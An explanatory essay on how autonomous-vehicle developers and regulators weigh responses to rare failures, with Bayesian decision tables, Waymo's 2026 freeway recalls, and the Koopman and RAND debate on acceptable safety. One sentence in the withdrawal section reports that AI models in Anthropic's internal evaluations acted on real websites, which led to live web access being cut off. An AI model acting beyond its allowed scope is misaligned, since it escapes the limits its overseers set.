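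Engineers should test a repaired system on the original failure, many small variations of it, and a large sample of ordinary driving. The first test shows whether the repair works in the known case, the variations show whether it depends on an exact position or speed, and the ordinary driving can reveal new faults. Replays are limited because other road users in a recording do not react to what the repaired car does differently. After the release, the developer should keep counting both the old failure and new kinds of failure that the repair could cause, and should track exposure as well as the number of events.

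## Deciding what to do after a rare failure

A company has to act on a serious failure before anyone has finished investigating it. Its cars are due back on the road the next morning, and sending them out is a decision too. Five responses are available, from the mildest to the most drastic:

- **Record** the failure, save the data and carry on.
- **Investigate** the cause while the system keeps running.
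- **Restrict** the system, so that it avoids the conditions in which it failed.
- **Roll back** to the previous version.
- **Withdraw** the system altogether.

A company can combine responses, for example by rolling back while it investigates. To choose among them, it needs evidence about failure rates, evidence from the failure itself and the downsides of each response.

### A decision procedure

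1. Save the data at once. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the state's rules for deploying driverless vehicles, requires cars to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and the data must survive for three years. The requirement covers only collisions, so a developer needs its own rule for near misses and illegal manoeuvres.
2. Compare the failure with the limits fixed before the test. If it is one that no other gain can offset, those limits already set the minimum response.
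3. Update the probability that the system is dangerous, using the likelihood ratio.
4. For each response, estimate the harm that will occur before better evidence arrives. Include harm from whatever replaces the system.
5. Add the cost of the response itself, and choose the lowest total.
6. Write down which findings would end the response and which would lead to a stricter one. Return to step 3 when the investigators report.

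Steps 4 and 5 give a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the suspected fault is real, H the harm that a response would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the response, in the same units as H. The response is worthwhile if p × H is greater than C, or

p > C / H.

A response therefore needs less evidence when its downsides are smaller. If a response would prevent four serious crashes when the fault is real, and its downsides are as bad as 0.4 of a serious crash, a 10% chance of a real fault is enough to justify it. If its downsides are as bad as three serious crashes, the chance has to be above 75%. Reversible responses usually have small downsides because the company can end them once it discovers they were a mistake.

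### One serious crash after an update

Suppose a fleet has 0.01 serious crashes per million miles, and human drivers on the same streets have 0.21. These are Waymo's published rates for its own cars and for human drivers, counting crashes with a serious injury or worse. The rest of the example is invented. The company installs a new software release that is probably as safe as the old one, but engineers see a 5% chance that a fault in it raises the rate to 0.21. The fleet then has one serious crash in 5 million miles.

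Over that distance, a good release would average 0.05 serious crashes and a dangerous one 1.05. The Poisson model gives:

| Serious crashes in 5 million miles | Probability if the release is good | Probability if it is dangerous | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the release is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 35% | 0.37 | 2% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 37% | 7.7 | 29% |
| 2 | 0.12% | 19% | 162 | 90% |

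A significance test is little help here. Tested against the old release's crash rate, the one crash has a p-value of 0.049, which is just significant, yet the new release is still more likely to be good than dangerous. At the human drivers' rate, we would expect almost exactly one crash. The 95% interval for the new release's rate runs from 0.005 to 1.1 crashes per million miles, which includes both the old release's rate of 0.01 and the human rate of 0.21.

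Suppose the investigation will take four weeks, during which the fleet would drive 20 million miles. The company can compare its options by the number of serious crashes to expect in that time:

| Response | If the release is good | If it is dangerous | With a 29% chance that it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the new release | 0.2 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Keep it on half the cars and roll back the rest | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
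| Roll back every car | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Withdraw the fleet, with human drivers replacing every mile | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Rolling back also does harm, because passengers lose the new release's improvements and engineers lose time. If four weeks of that is as bad as 0.4 of a serious crash, the total harm from rolling back is equivalent to 0.6 of a crash, less than half the harm from keeping the new release. Rolling back is the better choice when the chance of a fault is above 10%, so the company was right to install the release when that chance was 5%, and it should keep it after a clean record. After one crash it should roll back, even though the release will turn out to be good about 71% of the time.

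The answer is not very sensitive to the initial estimate of 5%. One crash raises the chance that the release is dangerous above 10% unless engineers initially put it below about 1.4%. The company can also calculate in advance how often the rule would produce a false alarm. A good release has a 4.9% chance of at least one serious crash in its first 5 million miles. A company that tests ten good releases a year over that distance would roll one back by mistake about every two years.

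A rollback is harder to justify if the new release fixed a known fault in the old one. For example, if the update made the cars stop for school buses, a rollback would undo that fix. The company would then have to add the fix to the old release or keep the cars away from school routes.

### How an investigation changes the answer

The 29% comes only from the number of crashes. Investigators can change it considerably by finding out what happened:

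| Finding | Chance that the new release is dangerous | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Another driver hit the car while it was waiting at a red light | 2% | Reinstall the new release |
| The car made a mistake, but the old release makes the same one in replays | 2% | Reinstall the new release, avoid the conditions that caused the crash, and repair both versions |
| New code caused the crash, and the old release avoids it in replays | 92% | Stay on the old release until engineers have repaired the new one |

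In the first case, the crash was equally likely with either kind of release, so it doesn't affect the calculation. The remaining evidence is 5 million miles without a serious crash caused by the software, so the chance falls to 2%, the same as after a clean record.

The second case gives the same probability for the same reason, if the shared fault is equally common in both versions. But the crash was avoidable, and rolling back the update would not prevent another. A company that looked only at the probability that the update was dangerous might reinstall the software and leave the fault in place.

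The 92% in the third case assumes that investigators are 30 times as likely to make such a finding if the release is dangerous as if it is good. The ratio of 30 is a judgement, but the decision hardly depends on its exact value. A ratio of only five would still leave a 67% chance that the release is dangerous, far above the threshold for keeping the old release.

### The cost of overreaction

Withdrawing the fleet is the worst option in the example, although it looks the most cautious. Even if the company were certain that the new release was dangerous, withdrawal would not reduce serious crashes, because human drivers would also have 4.2 over the 20 million miles. Withdrawal would lead to four more serious crashes than using the old release, or about 52 more over a year at the same pace.

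Human drivers might not replace all those miles, because some passengers would take a train or stay at home. If human drivers replaced less than a third of the miles, withdrawal would lead to fewer serious crashes than keeping the suspect release. It would lead to fewer than a rollback only if they replaced less than 5%. The people who stayed at home would also lose their trips.

Withdrawal makes more sense when there is no safe version to go back to, when the system is more dangerous than its replacement, or when the company has hidden evidence and nobody can trust its figures. People also lose less from withdrawal when the system does something that nobody needed done before. Anthropic cut off live web access in its internal evaluations after its models had acted on real websites, and the public lost little from that restriction.

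### California's restriction on Waymo

A regulator can often restrict a system instead of withdrawing it. By late May 2026, Waymo's cars had driven into closed highway construction zones 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Waymo first restricted highway driving in Phoenix, according to AutoConnectedCar's *Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries* (2026). On May 19, the day after the Bay Area incidents, it took the whole fleet off highways, and on June 8 it decided on a formal recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the fault to software that failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

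Waymo later resumed freeway service. On November 5, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo said the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo paused freeway rides in its other markets too, but continued to operate on city streets. By the end of the month, it had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The recalls addressed how the cars handled closed freeway lanes and their failure to stay stopped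 when police signalled by hand.

Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes doesn't cover these incidents, because the comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles. But the incidents themselves were strong evidence, because the fault had returned after a repair, it endangered construction workers, and several cars made the same mistake at the same place. The restriction removed that danger and kept the service running on city streets, where Waymo has its best evidence of safety. If the DMV had also stopped the city trips and human drivers had replaced them, there would have been about one extra serious crash for every 5 million miles, based on Waymo's figures.

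A company can use a quick fix in place of a proper repair. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman asks why Waymo did not issue recalls from the start, and how many other quick fixes the public has never heard about. A company should therefore announce any temporary measure publicly and state the condition for ending it. The DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, but has given no timetable.

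Waymo could express that condition in numbers. Suppose the faulty software entered one in 100 closures it encountered. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without entering a closure to show with 95% confidence that the new rate is at least ten times lower. Exposure should be measured in closures encountered, because Waymo would learn little about this fault from a million miles of open freeway. Waymo can collect many of these encounters safely, because it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

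### Waymo, Koopman and RAND on acceptable safety

The release example assumes that fewer serious crashes are always better. Three influential positions differ on how far that is true and on what a developer must show before its cars go on the road.

Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company identifies hazards, sets acceptance criteria for them and checks each candidate release against those criteria. It uses crash statistics only later, to confirm that the process works. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how monitoring after release shows whether the cars meet the metrics on which the company based its approval.

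This order is hard to avoid, because a new release has no crash record. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) addresses how to decide before deployment whether a car will be safer than a human driver. California requires both a description of the safety case and 50,000 miles of autonomous testing for an ordinary vehicle. The miles alone would prove little, because even with no serious crashes they would be compatible with a rate of up to 60 per million miles, nearly 300 times Waymo's human benchmark.

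In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman treats lower average harm as only one of several requirements. Cars should also drive defensively, obey traffic laws unless there is a good reason not to, and avoid behaviour for which a human driver could lose their licence. They should not shift substantial risk onto an identifiable group, such as pedestrians. Good results on one requirement cannot make up for failing another. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) adds that a comparison of net risk also leaves out ethical and equity concerns.

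Koopman supports this with a thought experiment. In it, robotaxis replace all human drivers in the United States, and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000. But every victim is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, killed by a speeding robotaxi that ran a red light. He thinks the public would reject this outcome, with good reason, even though it would save 30,000 lives a year.

RAND researchers emphasise the harm that delay can cause. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that compares early and late introduction under 500 sets of assumptions. In one comparison, automated cars that went on sale in the US in 2020, when they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and then improved over time would have saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators had waited until 2040 for nearly perfect cars,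 the cars would have saved 580,000 lives by the same date. Over the long term, early introduction saved more lives under every set of assumptions. Kalra's husband ran a robotics company developing driverless vehicles, but RAND says neither he nor his employers influenced the work.

### How each side can answer the others

Koopman can point out that the software that drove into construction zones had passed Waymo's safety process. He also notes that past crash data may not predict what happens after an update or a move to a new area. Waymo can reply that its data show no sign of such a shift in risk. It reports 93% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 86% fewer with injured cyclists, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. These results are a good answer about injuries on city streets, but they don't cover lawbreaking that has not yet hurt anyone.

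The two sides also disagree about extra traffic. Koopman wants to count harm per person as well as per mile, since cheap robotaxis could increase total driving. Waymo replies that traffic would have to grow by over 80% to cancel its benefits. This understates its case, because with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, its cars could drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. But that argument doesn't hold for passengers who would otherwise have taken a bus, since those trips replace hardly any human driving.

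RAND's best reply to Koopman is that extra requirements can also lead to deaths. Anyone who rejects the robotaxis in his thought experiment in favor of human drivers accepts 30,000 more deaths a year. Koopman can answer that he explicitly says developers need not wait for further improvement once their cars meet every requirement, so RAND's comparison with nearly perfect cars doesn't describe his position. He also allows that the public might become more forgiving if robotaxis proved 10 or 100 times safer than human drivers.

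Part of this disagreement is about whether Koopman is predicting what the public will accept or saying what it ought to accept. As a prediction, his argument has support from Kalra, who warns that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than anything else. She concludes that the right time to introduce the cars is probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". To defend the moral claim, Koopman would need to explain why the deaths of 10,000 children should outweigh the 40,000 deaths that human drivers would cause. He could argue that the children had no choice or that the cars were breaking the law, but many people would still choose the lower total.

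There is usually a third option, which is to repair or restrict the cars. If cars run red lights in school zones, for example, the operator could keep them out of those zones until engineers repair the fault. The deaths in Koopman's example would be unusually easy to prevent because they follow such a clear pattern. His requirements are therefore a good basis for ordering a repair or a restriction, even when nobody has been hurt, but a weaker basis for withdrawing a fleet that prevents many more injuries than it causes.

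RAND and Waymo agree more closely, and Waymo cites RAND's work in support of early deployment. But RAND's policy requires someone to know that the cars are 10% safer. Showing this for deaths would take about 51 billion miles by Kalra and Paddock's formula, and RAND acknowledges in its article that there is no accepted way to tell when a car has reached such a threshold. Waymo can reply that a safety case provides a way to tell. RAND could answer that a developer can also wait too long for its own criteria while people die in ordinary crashes.

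RAND's argument applies to introducing a technology and is much weaker against rolling back an update. In the release example, a new version that was 10% safer than human drivers would have 0.19 serious crashes per million miles, 19 times as many as the old version. Rolling back the update would not delay automated driving, because the fleet would keep carrying passengers and collecting data.

The example also shows why Waymo's position needs outside scrutiny, since the company itself writes the safety case that justifies the initial 5%. Outsiders can compare such claims with the company's history. If a developer says that 1% of its releases contain a serious fault, but three of its last 30 did, an evaluator should start with an estimate closer to 10%.

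### What an evaluator should report

The report should let readers retrace the decision and disagree with particular steps, so it needs to include the exposure, the number of failures at each level of severity, and an interval for each important rate. Scanlon and colleagues also ask researchers to describe where and how the vehicles operated and to state the limitations of the data.

They recommend reporting crashes per mile because miles per crash can mislead. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate, while going from 750,000 to a million cuts it by only 25%, although both add 250,000 miles. The benchmark must also use the same unit as the fleet's rate. A crash in the United States involves 1.8 vehicles on average. A fleet's rate usually counts its own vehicles in crashes, so comparing it with human crashes per mile would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous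 as it is.

The report should also give the smallest detectable rate, the lowest true failure rate at which the test would have a good chance, such as 80%, of showing at least one failure. For an 80% chance and an exposure of n, this rate is 1.61/n. For 5 million miles, that is 0.32 serious crashes per million miles, so the test in the release example would often show no serious crashes even if the software were as dangerous as a human driver. Lowering the detectable rate to 0.21 would take 7.7 million miles.

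A tail measure such as CVaR is worth including if there are enough graded failures to calculate it. Every severe event needs its own entry that gives the cause or says it is unknown. California's DMV can ask a manufacturer for much of this information, including all incidents of the same type, the software version, the contributing factors and any steps to prevent a repeat.

A completed report for the release example might look like this, with invented details:

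| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and conditions | Release B, without a human driver, on city streets in three cities, from March 1 to 8. No freeways or snow. |
| Exposure | 5.0 million miles, with no software changes |
| Vehicles in crashes, by worst injury | Death: 0. Serious injury: 1. Lesser injury: 3. No injury: 9. |
| Serious injury or worse, per million miles | 0.20 (95% interval 0.005 to 1.1). Old release: 0.01. Human drivers: 0.21. |
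| Any injury, per million miles | 0.80 (95% interval 0.22 to 2.0). Old release: 0.67. Human drivers: 3.77. |
| Smallest detectable rate | 0.32 serious crashes per million miles, with 80% probability |
| Tail measure | None, because it would depend on a single crash |
| Severe event | The car turned left across a cyclist's path at dusk and broke the cyclist's leg. New tracking code had lost the cyclist behind a bus for 0.8 seconds. The old release stopped in time in all 200 replays. |
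| Similar events in the logs | Six other cyclists lost behind large vehicles, with no contact |
| Decision rule, set on February 20 | Roll back if the chance of a dangerous release exceeds 10% |
| Chance that the release is dangerous | 5% before the test, 29% after the crash, 92% after the investigation |
| Response | Rolled back on March 8. Engineers may reinstall the release after the repaired code passes the original case, 1,000 variations of it and the full set of ordinary drives. |
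| Main limitations | The initial 5% is the developer's estimate. The old release's rate comes from several earlier versions combined. |

The entry for any injury lists four crashes, close to the 3.4 that the old release would average over this distance, so a reader who saw only that entry would find nothing wrong with the new software. The tracking fault appears only in the account of the one serious crash and in the six harmless events that investigators found by searching for the same pattern.
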